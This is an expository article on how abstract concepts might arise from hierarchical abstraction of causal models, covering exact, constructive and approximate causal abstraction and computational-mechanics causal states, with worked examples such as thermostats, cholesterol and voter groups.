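# Forming concepts by hierarchical abstraction of causal regularities

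## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Forming concepts by hierarchical abstraction of causal regularities is a proposal about where abstract concepts come from. A concept, roughly, is a unit of thought that groups many different things together, as "temperature" or "predator" does. According to the proposal, a learner starts with detailed patterns of cause and effect, finds that most of the detail does not affect the outcomes of interest, and replaces it with a few summary variables that have causal laws of their own. The learner then summarizes those variables in the same way. The proposal combines ideas from philosophers of science who ask how scientists in one field can ignore the details of another, computer scientists who study causal models and reinforcement learning, and psychologists who study how people represent causes.

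A heated room illustrates the first step. Its air contains some 10²⁷ molecules, each with a position and a velocity, and a thermostat on the wall switches the heating on when the air around it falls below 20 degrees. Swapping the velocities of two molecules, or of a billion pairs, would not affect the heating, because the thermostat responds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules near its sensor. Temperature measures that average, so one number can replace the full list of positions and velocities, at least for predicting when the heating comes on.

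Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, defines this relation as "conditional irrelevance". Suppose that fine and coarse variables both make a difference to some effect. The fine variables are conditionally irrelevant if, once the coarse variables are fixed, no further change to the fine ones that is consistent with those fixed values alters the effect. This condition is strict because it covers every such change, however unlikely. If the fast molecules gathered beside the sensor and the slow ones in the far corner, the room's average temperature would be the same, but the heating would stay off. This arrangement would almost never arise by chance, though a radiator under the thermostat produces a mild version of it every day. The average temperature near the sensor is therefore a better summary than the average over the whole room, and a learner has to find it.

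Woodward treats conditional irrelevance as a matter of degree and as relative to the effect in question. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, use little from molecular theory beyond a few parameters such as viscosity. The classical statistical theory of dilute gases accounts well for many phenomena but fails on specific heats (how much energy it takes to warm a substance), which physicists need quantum mechanics to explain.

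### Causal models, interventions and macro-variables

A structural causal model, the usual way to write down causes, is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. In the heated room, one equation might give the state of the heating as a function of the temperature and the dial setting. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small circuit as an example. Four inputs, A1 to A4, each take the value 0 or 1. B1 equals 1 when A1 and A2 agree and 0 when they differ. B2 follows the same rule for A3 and A4, and C follows it for B1 and B2. When all four inputs are 0, B1, B2 and C all equal 1.

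An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If B2 in the circuit is forced to 0, C drops to 0, while A3 and A4 keep their values, because the intervention cuts the link into B2 and has no effect upstream. Holding a lit match under the thermostat intervenes on the temperature at the sensor, so the heating goes off, but the weather outside doesn't change. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) defines a causal model as any model that distinguishes acting from observing. In the standard notation, p(y | x) is the probability of y given that one observes x, and p(y | do(x)) is its probability given that one brings x about.

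A macro-variable is a variable of a coarse model whose value is computed from several variables of a detailed model, as temperature is computed from molecular velocities. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) summarises a recipe by Chalupka and colleagues for making macro-variables. The recipe groups two values of the detailed cause together if setting the cause to either of them gives the same probabilities for the effect. Each group then becomes one value of the macro-variable. For the thermostat with a fixed dial, the recipe yields a variable even coarser than temperature, with the two values "below 20" and "20 or above". Temperature in degrees is useful only when other effects are considered, or when somebody turns the dial.

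### Causal regularities and correlations

Correlations are easier to find than causes, but they can mislead badly, as a thermostat shows. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller whose output changes at a rate proportional to the gap between a sensed value and a target. The sensed value is the sum of that output and an outside disturbance. In a thermostat, the output is the heating, the sensed value is the room temperature and the disturbance is the weather. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, heating and room temperature had a correlation of 0.002, although each directly causes the other. Heating and weather had a correlation of −0.999, although the weather affects the heating only through the room temperature.

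The near-zero figure follows from the controller's design rather than its particular settings. The temperature gap is proportional to the rate of change of the heating, and Kennaway proves that a smoothly varying, bounded quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change over the long run. A learner that compressed its experience by correlation alone would link the heating to the weather and discard the room temperature, the one variable that connects them.

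Observation alone can sometimes reveal causal effects. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) gives the example of a house whose owner measures the outdoor temperature X each morning and sets the amount of cooling C (negative for heating) to offset it. The indoor temperature Y equals X − C plus noise. To keep Y at a target y₀ on average, the owner sets C to X − y₀, with some error in measuring and tuning. Substituting this into the equation for Y cancels X and leaves y₀ plus noise, so the indoor temperature shows no trace of the outdoor temperature, even though the outdoor temperature directly affects it. But a regression of Y on both X and C recovers their equal and opposite effects, provided that the owner's control is imperfect. The owner's errors make C vary independently of X, as a small accidental experiment would.

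Deliberate experiments do the same thing more reliably. In Lange and Kording's example, a sceptic who has only seen a light switch and a light change together can suspect that a third party controls both. The sceptic has less reason to suspect this after flipping the switch at an arbitrary moment and seeing the light come on. A causal regularity, in the sense the proposal needs, is a pattern that still holds when somebody changes the cause from outside, whereas a correlation only describes which values occur together.

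### Agents and world models

Much of the work on building such hierarchies comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its basic model is the Markov decision process, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) define in *Discovering Temporal Structure* by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward at each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a heating controller, the states could be pairs of indoor and outdoor temperatures, the actions heating and not heating, and the reward comfort minus the cost of fuel.

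A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, usually given the agent's actions. For the room, it would take the action "turn the dial to 22" and forecast the next hour's temperatures. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, finds no consensus on the term's meaning and proposes to define a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. This is close to the proposal about concepts, since it makes compression the aim and treats simulation as a consequence. *World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise calls the core idea "predictive abstraction", and distinguishes world models from predictors in general by their dependence on actions.

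Such models are attractive for a theory of concepts because they can be reused. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that an agent without one has to relearn its behaviour whenever the reward changes, whereas a model of how the room warms up could be used both to save fuel and to keep the room comfortable. Oh also distinguishes explicit world models, which can be run forward step by step, from implicit ones, whose predictive structure is in a network's representations, with no separate component to run.

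Predicting the results of actions does not by itself make a world model causal. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that the label covers predictors, compressed representations and models of causal mechanisms. They give conditions under which a prediction that takes the action as an input is also a prediction of what the action causes. The main condition is that somebody randomised the actions or that no unmeasured factor influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose a household turns up the heating whenever it expects guests, who also warm the room. A model trained on that household's records, with no variable for guests, will predict the temperature there on ordinary evenings quite well but overestimate how much turning up the heating warms the room.

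### Three senses of abstraction

Researchers use "abstraction" for at least three operations, and the argument for the proposal is easy to misjudge if one runs them together.

Describing a room by its temperature instead of its molecules groups states, so that many detailed conditions of the room count as one coarse condition. Lange and Kording give the example of a heap of marbles spilling over a surface, where people think about the heap's average speed or total volume instead of single collisions. Grouping typically goes wrong when the grouped states lead to different successors. In a small example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), state 2a leads to state 3 and state 2b leads to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged, the successor of the merged state depends on how the agent got there, and no Markov decision process over the merged states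 is faithful to the original. Real rooms have the same problem, because "18 degrees" covers both a room whose radiators are already hot and a room whose radiators are cold, and in ten minutes the two will have different temperatures.

An agent can also group stretches of time. "Warm the house before breakfast" covers hours of switching the heating on and off. Reinforcement learning formalizes this idea as an option, which consists of a policy for acting, a rule for where it can start and a rule for when it stops. Klissarov and colleagues note that a plan of hundreds of elementary steps may shrink to a handful of choices between options. An agent can use options while still observing its surroundings in full detail, so it can group time without grouping states.

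People also group whole cases into kinds. Kennaway counts a room thermostat, a car's cruise control and the regulation of body temperature in mammals as control systems. They share an arrangement of causes, in which something senses a quantity and acts to cancel whatever disturbs it, even though their materials have nothing in common. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a statistical model of how a learner might form such groupings. At the lower level, the learner works out what makes a particular firm succeed, and at the higher level, what the causal graphs of firms tend to look like. It might learn, for instance, that success generally has several interacting causes and no dominant one, and then expect the same of the next firm.

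A result about one of these operations does not automatically apply to the others. For example, a proof that temperature can stand for molecules gives no reason to put thermostats and mammals in the same class. Many of the concepts people find most abstract group unlike things together in this second way.

### The argument in five premises

Theorists disagree about what concepts are, so it is easier to judge whether hierarchical abstraction produces them by looking at what concepts do. The concept of temperature, for example, has four functions. It sorts cases, such as baths that are too hot and baths that are not. It supports inferences about new cases, so a person who has never touched a particular pan can expect a burn from it. It combines with other concepts, as in "temperature difference". And people use it in new tasks, from heating a room to diagnosing a fever. A variable that only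 sorts, like the pass-or-fail light at the end of a production line, meets one of these four criteria and hardly counts as a concept.

The argument then goes like this:

1. Much of the detail in a causal system makes no difference to its coarse outcomes.
2. There is an exact test of whether a coarse model keeps the causal structure of a detailed one.
3. A learner can repeat the step from detailed to coarse on its own output.
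4. A learner can find the coarse variables from experience, without anyone supplying them.
5. The variables found in this way do the work of concepts.

If all five hold, a learner that begins with detailed causal experience can build up a stock of concepts, level by level. That would show that forming concepts this way is possible, but not that people actually do it, let alone for all their concepts. The concept "prime number", for example, has no obvious lower-level causal details to abstract from.

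*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) gives a general defence of the claim that detail drops out. If a large-scale phenomenon is reproducible, then the microscopic details that nobody reproduced cannot matter to it. Thermostats, for example, work even though nobody has ever set up the same room twice down to the molecules. However, the defence covers only phenomena that recur, and some everyday summaries are less reliable than temperature.

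*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with two pairs of variables, in which X1 influences Y1 and Y2 influences X2. Raising the average of the two Xs by changing X1 also changes the average of the two Ys, but raising it by the same amount by changing X2 does not. An agent able to change only X1 and Y1 will conclude that the X average causes the Y average, and an agent able to change only X2 and Y2 will conclude the reverse. The paper argues that causal talk in real life is often about variables like these, where the effect of an intervention depends heavily on how it is carried out. If so, the premise is true of gases but doubtful for much of economics and medicine.

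An exact test is supposed to catch the bad cases. It requires that intervening on the detailed model and then summarising gives the same answer as summarising first and then intervening on the coarse model. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) says more simply that it makes sense to cluster variables only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. However, Lorenz and Tull (2026) report in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the field has several closely related definitions of abstraction and no agreement on which of them suits which situation. A learner may also not need exactness, and *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) extends the theory to summaries that don't meet the usual condition.

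The everyday evidence that the step repeats is the way people explain things. Lange and Kording give the example of a bicycle, which people explain by its gears, the gears by sprockets and chain links, and those by the properties of metal. This shows that people hold several levels at once, but the explanations move down from a level they already have to the one beneath it. The learner in the proposal has to move up, without knowing in advance what the next level contains.

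*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) gives a method for constructing macro-variables from detailed data without an expert to define them. It also acknowledges that the result may be barely coarser than the original data. Whether a given system has useful macro-variables is an empirical question, so a learner may find none even when the method works correctly.

People seem to prefer such variables. In three studies with 1,391 participants, Kinney and Lombrozo (2023), in *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation*, found that people choosing between causal models preferred the more compressed one when other things were equal, and accepted some loss of information. *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024) develops the theory behind this, in which the best trade-off depends on what the lost information is worth to a particular agent in a particular context.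 Two learners with different purposes could therefore form different variables from the same room. The studies measured a preference between models and do not show that people find the variables for themselves.

The last premise is the most open to dispute. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018), a survey from developmental robotics, calls it naive to regard a reinforcement learner's discrete states and actions as symbols or concepts just because people can interpret them, and counts such groupings as only one part of how symbols arise. Lange and Kording are friendlier to causal accounts, but they still hold that knowing causes is only part of knowing what a bicycle is. The rest includes knowing what bicycles look like, how they relate to other means of transport, and perhaps remembering falling off one.

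## When a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one

The exact test in the argument's second premise requires that intervening and then summarizing give the same result as summarizing and then intervening. The test's several versions differ mainly in which interventions they cover, so the same coarse model can pass one version and fail another.

### Two routes to one answer

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) defined an exact transformation between causal models in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, and most later work starts from this definition. It uses two maps. The abstraction map τ sends each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one, for example a list of molecular velocities to a temperature. A second map, ω, sends each intervention on the detailed model to an intervention on the coarse one, for example speeding up the molecules in a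 particular way to setting the temperature to 25 degrees. Each model has a list of allowed interventions, which normally includes doing nothing.

Now take any allowed intervention i on the detailed model. One route is to carry out i there, which gives a probability for each detailed state, and then to apply τ. The other is to translate i into ω(i) and carry that out in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes lead to the same probability distribution for every allowed i:

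τ applied to P(detailed state | do(i)) = P(coarse state | do(ω(i)))

The map ω must meet two conditions. First, every intervention in the coarse model needs at least one counterpart in the detailed model. Otherwise, the coarse model would contain interventions that nobody could carry out. Second, ω must preserve order. If one detailed intervention includes another, as "remove both light bulbs" includes "remove the left bulb", then the translation of the larger intervention must include the translation of the smaller one.

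The order condition is less obvious than the other, but it is also needed. Suppose X1 varies at random, X2 always equals −X1, and the coarse model has a variable for their sum. Without intervention, the sum is always 0. If somebody sets X2 to 0, the sum varies because X2 no longer cancels X1. One could build a coarse model in which the sum varies without intervention, translate "do nothing" as "set the sum to 0", and translate "set X2 to 0" as "do nothing". The distributions would match, but the coarse model would represent the undisturbed system as one that had been intervened on.

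A coarse model that passes the full test can replace the detailed one for any question about the allowed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that its macro-variables are causal entities in their own right, and that a claim such as "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only if the model passes. They also prove that a chain of exact transformations is itself exact, so several levels can be stacked.

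### Averages with a law and averages without one

Averaging is the simplest way to make a macro-variable, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove when it works for linear systems. Take two causes, X1 and X2, and two effects that depend on them without noise:

Y1 = X1 + 3·X2
Y2 = 2·X1

The coarse model contains only the mean of the Xs and the mean of the Ys. Setting X to (4, 0) gives Y = (4, 8), and setting X to (0, 4) gives Y = (12, 0). Both inputs have a mean of 2, and both outputs have a mean of 6. The law "mean Y = 3 × mean X" holds for these and all other inputs because each X has the same total effect on the Ys. A unit of X1 adds 1 to Y1 and 2 to Y2, for a total of 3, and a unit of X2 adds 3 to Y1.

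If the first equation is instead Y1 = X1 + X2, the input (4, 0) still gives a mean Y of 6, but (0, 4) gives Y = (4, 0), with a mean of 2. The mean of X is 2 in both cases, so no law relating the two means can be right.

In general, with n causes and m effects, the condition is that every column of the matrix of effects adds up to the same number a, and the law is then mean Y = (an/m) × mean X. The original theorem omits the n; Beckers and Halpern give the correct factor in *Abstracting Causal Models*. The allowed interventions set all the Xs at once, all the Ys at once, or both. Setting X1 alone is not allowed, because it shifts the mean of X without fixing it.

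The second system can still be coarsened with a weighted sum, although the plain average fails. The sum 3·X1 + X2 is always twice the mean of Y, so it predicts that mean exactly. A learner that tried only plain averages would wrongly conclude that the system had no useful macro-variable for the causes.

Exact transformations can also compress time. Suppose each hour's room temperature is half the previous hour's plus the heating h. If h is held constant, the temperature settles at 2h, so heating of 10 gives 20 degrees. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of linear systems, a model of these resting values is an exact transformation of the step-by-step model. They allow only interventions that hold a variable at one value for all time, so heating that switches on and off every hour has no counterpart in the coarse model.

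### Why one voter's ballot is off limits

The list of allowed interventions matters even more in an example by Beckers and Halpern. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition, and the campaign for it can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each advertisement, each vote and the total. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The coarse model keeps the advertisements but replaces the 99 votes with three group totals, and the overall total with a variable for which side won.

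If campaigners can intervene only on the advertisements, the coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. Running the first advertisement in the detailed model and then counting the votes by group gives the same distribution as running it in the coarse model.

Suppose, however, that somebody forces voter 3 to vote in favour. The other 32 members of the group can still vote either way, so the group's total could be anything from 1 to 33. No coarse intervention has this effect. Setting the total to 20 rules out every other value, and doing nothing still allows a total of 0. The modeller therefore has to exclude interventions on single voters. That is reasonable for a campaign manager who buys advertising, but someone who bribes individual voters needs the detailed model.

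### Tightening the definition

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive, and they tighten it in four steps.

Their first complaint is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide mistakes. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, and in the detailed model the switch is off with probability 1. A coarse model in which the lamp never lights could pass the test if no allowed intervention turned the switch on. A *uniform transformation* has to work for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions, including distributions under which the switch is sometimes on. Equivalently, each background condition of the detailed model needs a counterpart in the coarse model that gives matching results under every allowed intervention.

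Modellers can still cheat through their choice of ω. Suppose a switch operates a lamp in one model, while the two are unconnected in another. The first model allows only interventions that set the switch, and the second allows only those that set the switch and lamp both on or both off. If ω pairs "switch on" with "switch and lamp both on", and likewise for off, the results always agree. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link. Modellers can also give the "coarse" model an extra variable that τ always sets to 1, and let the model behave arbitrarily when that variable is 0.

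An *abstraction* in Beckers and Halpern's sense rules out both tricks. Every coarse state must correspond to some detailed state, and τ alone determines ω. To translate a detailed intervention, one lists all the detailed states compatible with it and applies τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, that coarse intervention is the translation; otherwise, there is none. For example, fixing all 33 votes in a group translates to setting the group's total, but forcing only voter 3's vote has no translation. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) reaches a similar result in a framework that starts from probabilities instead of equations and doesn't require finding a separate map between interventions.

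The modeller can still choose a short, convenient list of interventions, but a *strong abstraction* removes that freedom. It has to hold for every detailed intervention that has a translation, and every possible coarse intervention needs a detailed counterpart. Some sensible models fail this test. For example, a detailed model might describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, and a coarse model by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height could still be anything, so the intervention translates to "do nothing". Doing nothing would leave the energies unchanged, but if an object moves at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, doubling its mass from 1 to 2 kilograms doubles both. The energy model is still an abstraction if the only interventions allowed are those that set mass, velocity and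 height together, and Beckers and Halpern consider it a useful one.

Finally, a *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction that sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters, computes each macro-variable from its own cluster and drops any variables left over. If clusters overlap, an intervention that counts as doing nothing at the macro level can still change the macro-variables' probabilities. For example, let X1, X2 and X3 be independent and equal to 0 or 1, let Y1 be 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and let Y2 be 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. Setting X3 to 0 leaves all four combinations of Y1 and Y2 possible, so it counts as doing nothing to them, but both become more likely to be 0 together. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, apart from technicalities, every strong abstraction is constructive. They expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice.

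Calories have the required form. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2023) describe a study of restaurant meals and body mass in which carbohydrate, fat and protein form one cluster. The macro-variable, calories, is 4 times the grams of carbohydrate, plus 9 times the grams of fat, plus 4 times the grams of protein. Thus 90 grams of carbohydrate and 40 grams of fat each come to 360 calories. The example first groups three variables, then groups the combinations of their values that give the same number of calories.

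Another approach groups only the variables. It clusters the nodes of a causal graph and draws an arrow between two clusters wherever an arrow joined their members. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, show that such groupings correspond to abstractions that keep every distinction among the values. Clustering simplifies the graph, but anyone who wants fewer states must still decide which values to merge.

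### Two hard cases

The right form does not guarantee faithfulness. The calorie variable is faithful only if body mass depends on the number of calories and not on their source. Researchers long made a similar assumption about total cholesterol. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, experimenters assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered their total cholesterol and got contradictory results. Higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease in some studies and increased it in others.

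Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. According to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, just as the inputs (4, 0) and (0, 4) had the same mean but different results. The effect of changing total cholesterol depends on how much of the change comes from each component, so Rubenstein and colleagues propose keeping LDL and HDL as separate variables.

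Fluids raise a different difficulty: the coarse variables seem good, but the detailed model may divide up the world in an unsuitable way. Wentworth's blog post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* considers a fluid made of many small colliding balls. A coarse model gives the density and momentum of the fluid in each region. One detailed model gives the same quantities on a much finer grid, so each coarse region depends on its own fixed block of fine cells, as a constructive abstraction requires. Another detailed model gives the position and momentum of every ball. It contains the same information, but the balls move between regions, so no fixed sorting of them into clusters can match the regions.

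Wentworth offered the ball model as a counterexample to the conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive. He withdrew it in the comments because the fluid model is not an abstraction of the ball model under Beckers and Halpern's definition. One obstacle is that setting the density in one region means placing some balls inside it and all the others outside, which also fixes the density everywhere else. His replacement counterexample is a system that scrambles the order of its variables according to another variable, σ. A coarse model that unscrambles them needs σ for every macro-variable, so the clusters overlap. He asked readers to look for flaws in this counterexample.

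The withdrawal damages the definitions more than the original counterexample would have. Fluid mechanics is among the most successful coarse models, so a test that rejects it when the detailed model describes particles is too strict in at least some respects. Everyday concepts often have changing members too. The length of a queue depends on who is standing in it, and a concept of "queue" that applied only to a fixed list of people would be useless. Wentworth suggests letting the clusters depend on the variables' values, which would cover queues and fluids, but he does not work out the resulting definition.

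### How wrong a coarse model may be

Most scientific models are only roughly right about the systems they summarize, so an all-or-nothing test would reject nearly all of them. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) therefore measures how much the results of the two routes differ. Its main example is the climate pattern El Niño. The detailed variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues had earlier used them to learn a coarse model with one variable for wind and one for temperature. One value of the temperature variable matched what climate scientists would call El Niño. The coarse model's predictions were informative but not exact.

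For each allowed intervention and background condition, we measure the distance between the coarse states that the two routes produce. The coarse model's error is the largest of these distances, when the background conditions of the two models are matched in the way that makes this error smallest. An error of 0 means the abstraction is exact. Beckers and colleagues let the user choose the distance measure, since one researcher may care about mistakes in a variable that another ignores.

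For example, in the averaging system without a law, the true mean of Y is (3·X1 + X2)/2. Suppose a learner nevertheless adopts the law "mean Y = 2 × mean X", or X1 + X2. The error for any input is half the difference between X1 and X2, so the law is exact for (2, 2) and off by 2 for (4, 0) and (0, 4). If X1 and X2 can never differ by more than 0.2, the error is at most 0.1, and the law may be good enough.

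The worst case can be misleading, though, because it may be very unlikely. Someone who sets a room's temperature to 70 degrees Fahrenheit does not usually do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a heater with a fan makes that even less likely. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a probability distribution over the detailed ways of carrying out each coarse intervention, and average the error over it. If setting the mean of X to 2 produces (2, 2) in 98% of cases and (4, 0) and (0, 4) in 1% each, the expected error is 0.04, compared with a worst case of 2. This relaxes Woodward's conditional irrelevance, which makes no exception for improbable cases. A drawback is that the quality of a coarse model now depends on the equipment, so the same law is more accurate on average in a room with a fan.

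An approximate model often combines an idealization with an exact summary. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as colliding without friction, then replaces their kinetic energies with a temperature. Beckers and colleagues prove that whenever the macro-variables come from separate clusters, one can alter the detailed model's equations so that the coarse model abstracts it exactly. This can be impossible without separate clusters.

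### Summaries that lose something relevant

Measuring the error doesn't settle what "raise total cholesterol" or "set the mean to 2" should mean when the details matter. Xia and Bareinboim's *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* starts from the condition these cases violate, which it calls the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects, as described in the coarse model's terms. Earlier definitions of abstraction depend on this condition, but it is hard to verify in practice because nobody has the true detailed model.

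In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans, two cheap and one expensive, and an analyst keeps only the labels "cheap" and "expensive". The first cheap plan pays a claim with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so the effect of putting a customer on a "cheap" plan is ambiguous. Half of each company's customers have the expensive plan. Among the rest, 80% have the first cheap plan at the reputable company, compared with 20% at the other.

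Xia and Bareinboim's solution, which they call a projected abstraction, treats "put the customer on a cheap plan" as choosing a cheap plan at random, in each company's usual proportions. The probability of payment is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the reputable company and 0.26 at the other. Which cheap plan the customer has becomes part of the coarse model's unobserved background, because the label doesn't include it. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, with interventions defined this way, they can construct a coarse model that agrees with the detailed one on every question the coarse variables can express, including questions about what would have happened otherwise.

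This has two drawbacks. In the detailed model, the company affects payment only through the plan. The coarse model also needs a direct arrow from company to payment, because knowing the company helps predict which cheap plan the customer probably has. A causal graph of the compressed variables can therefore contain direct links that correspond to no mechanism in the detailed model. The coarse law is also less stable. If the reputable company began to split its cheap customers evenly between the two plans, 0.74 would fall to 0.50, although neither plan had changed. The odds also need not be set to the usual proportions, and other choices give other coarse models. A variable like "cheap plan" is useful to a learner as long as the mix of plans behind it stays the same, which makes it much less dependable than temperature.

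### A common form for the definitions

Lorenz and Tull unify most of these definitions with one equation. They treat a model as a way of answering queries about interventions or other things. A coarse query and a detailed query match if summarizing an input with τ and then answering the coarse query gives the same result as answering the detailed query and then summarizing its output. An abstraction is a systematic pairing of queries that match in this way. They use category theory, the study of processes and how they combine, in which such a pairing is called a "natural transformation" between the models.

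The pairing can run in either direction. An upward abstraction maps a specific detailed intervention to its counterpart in the coarse model, as ω does. Exact transformations are upward abstractions. A downward abstraction starts from a coarse query, such as the effect of setting a given macro-variable, and assigns a detailed query to it. Constructive abstractions are downward abstractions, and every downward abstraction yields a corresponding upward one. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward direction is more fundamental, although most authors present their definitions in the upward direction.

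They also define a stricter kind of abstraction. The coarse model must still give the right results under interventions, as in an ordinary constructive abstraction, but each coarse mechanism must also match its own arrangement of detailed mechanisms. How often real examples meet this standard is an open question. So the second premise is true in a qualified sense. There are several exact tests of faithfulness, each relative to a choice of interventions or other queries, and which test to use depends on what the coarse model is for.

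### Checking a map and choosing one

All these tests require a proposed map and a proposed coarse model, and a learner starts with neither. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. Some useless maps always pass their test, such as one that leaves every state unchanged and so compresses nothing, or one that sends every state to the same value and so predicts nothing. In the voting example, if the campaign can intervene only on the advertisements, the transformation is exact whether one keeps all 99 votes, the three group totals or only the overall total.

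Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) point out in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* that, in one looser framework, any map that reaches every coarse state counts as an abstraction, however badly it distorts causes and effects. An error measure then has to separate good maps from bad ones, but it cannot do this alone, because the useless maps above have an error of 0.

Xia and Bareinboim call the existing definitions "declarative" because they specify when one given model is an abstraction of another, but in practice neither model is available. Researchers who test neural networks against causal models can at least inspect the whole network. Xia and Bareinboim's own method trains a coarse model on detailed data. An economist could use it to estimate the effect of gross domestic product on average income from separate figures for consumption, investment, government spending, imports and exports, but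 would first have to decide that these five belong together and supply assumptions about what causes what. A more flexible version learns its own representation of each variable, so it depends less on ready-made clusters.

Learners also rarely start with one complete detailed model. Schooltink and Zennaro give the example of an ecologist who wants a coarse model of deer, squirrels, predators and hunting. One existing study covers hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, and another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Neither describes the whole system, and they differ in detail. Schooltink and Zennaro extend the consistency test so that each study can map into its own part of the coarse model, with the two species of deer merging into one variable. The ecologist still has to choose that variable. Merging the species is harmless if wolves and hunters affect them alike,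 but even then the test gives no reason to prefer one "deer" variable to two separate species. The ecologist needs a further reason to merge them, such as wanting a simpler model or caring only about the total number of deer.

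## Which differences between states can be ignored

A learner needs a reason to merge two detailed states, just as an ecologist needs one to merge two species of deer into one variable. Three rules each merge as many states as they can while preserving something specific. Causal states preserve the forecast of the future, causal feature learning preserves the effect of an intervention, and bisimulation preserves the rewards and transitions that follow each of an agent's actions. The rules often give different answers for the same pair of states, so the choice of rule partly determines which concepts a learner can form.

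### Histories with the same future

The physicist James Crutchfield proposed causal states in 1989 to describe the structure of unpredictable systems, such as turbulent fluids, from measurements alone. Earlier methods had failed whenever the researcher guessed the wrong kind of equation. Crutchfield (2017) states the rule in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future." More exactly, two histories belong to the same causal state if each possible future sequence, of any length, has the same probability after one history as after the other.

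Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, apply the rule to a source that emits 0s and 1s. After a 0, it always emits a 1. After a 1, it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Only the last symbol affects what comes next, so a history ending in 0111 and one ending in 0101 give the same probabilities for the whole future. All histories ending in 1 therefore form one causal state, A, and all histories ending in 0 form another, B. The source moves to B when it emits a 0 and is in A after it emits a 1.

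Since the source enters B only from A, and does so half the time, it spends half as long in B as in A. That makes 2/3 of the time in A and 1/3 in B. The memory needed to keep track of the state is the entropy of these two shares:

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Remembering the last three symbols instead would take about 2.25 bits, according to *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007), and would not improve the forecast.

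Someone who knows only that two-thirds of the symbols are 1s has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Knowing the state reduces this to an average of 2/3 of a bit, since the uncertainty is 1 bit in A and zero in B. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) gives the same figure as the process's rate of unavoidable surprise. The learner must therefore store 0.92 bits to remove about 0.25 bits of uncertainty, because no smaller memory predicts as well.

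Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove this in general. Causal states predict as well as the full past, no equally good predictor needs less memory, and any predictor that matches them on both counts is the same set of states, apart from histories that have zero probability. Histories from different causal states have different futures, so a rival grouping that mixes them predicts less precisely than one that keeps them apart. A rival that predicts equally well can therefore differ from the causal states only by subdividing them, which takes extra memory. In the example, grouping histories by their last two symbols gives three groups (01, 10 and 11), each occurring a third of the time. This grouping takes 1.58 bits of memory and predicts no better than A and B.

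Causal states need not correspond to a fixed length of recent history. Barnett and Crutchfield also describe a source whose 1s always come in even-length blocks between 0s. After an even number of 1s, either symbol may follow, but after an odd number the next must be a 1. No window of fixed length is enough to predict this source, because a block can be longer than the window. Two causal states are enough, one for an even number of 1s since the last 0 and one for an odd number. A learner that found these states would have formed a simple category that isn't visible in any single observation.

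A process's epsilon-machine consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them, with each transition labelled by the symbol it emits. The current state and the next symbol always determine the next state, so a learner can discard each symbol after using it to update the state.

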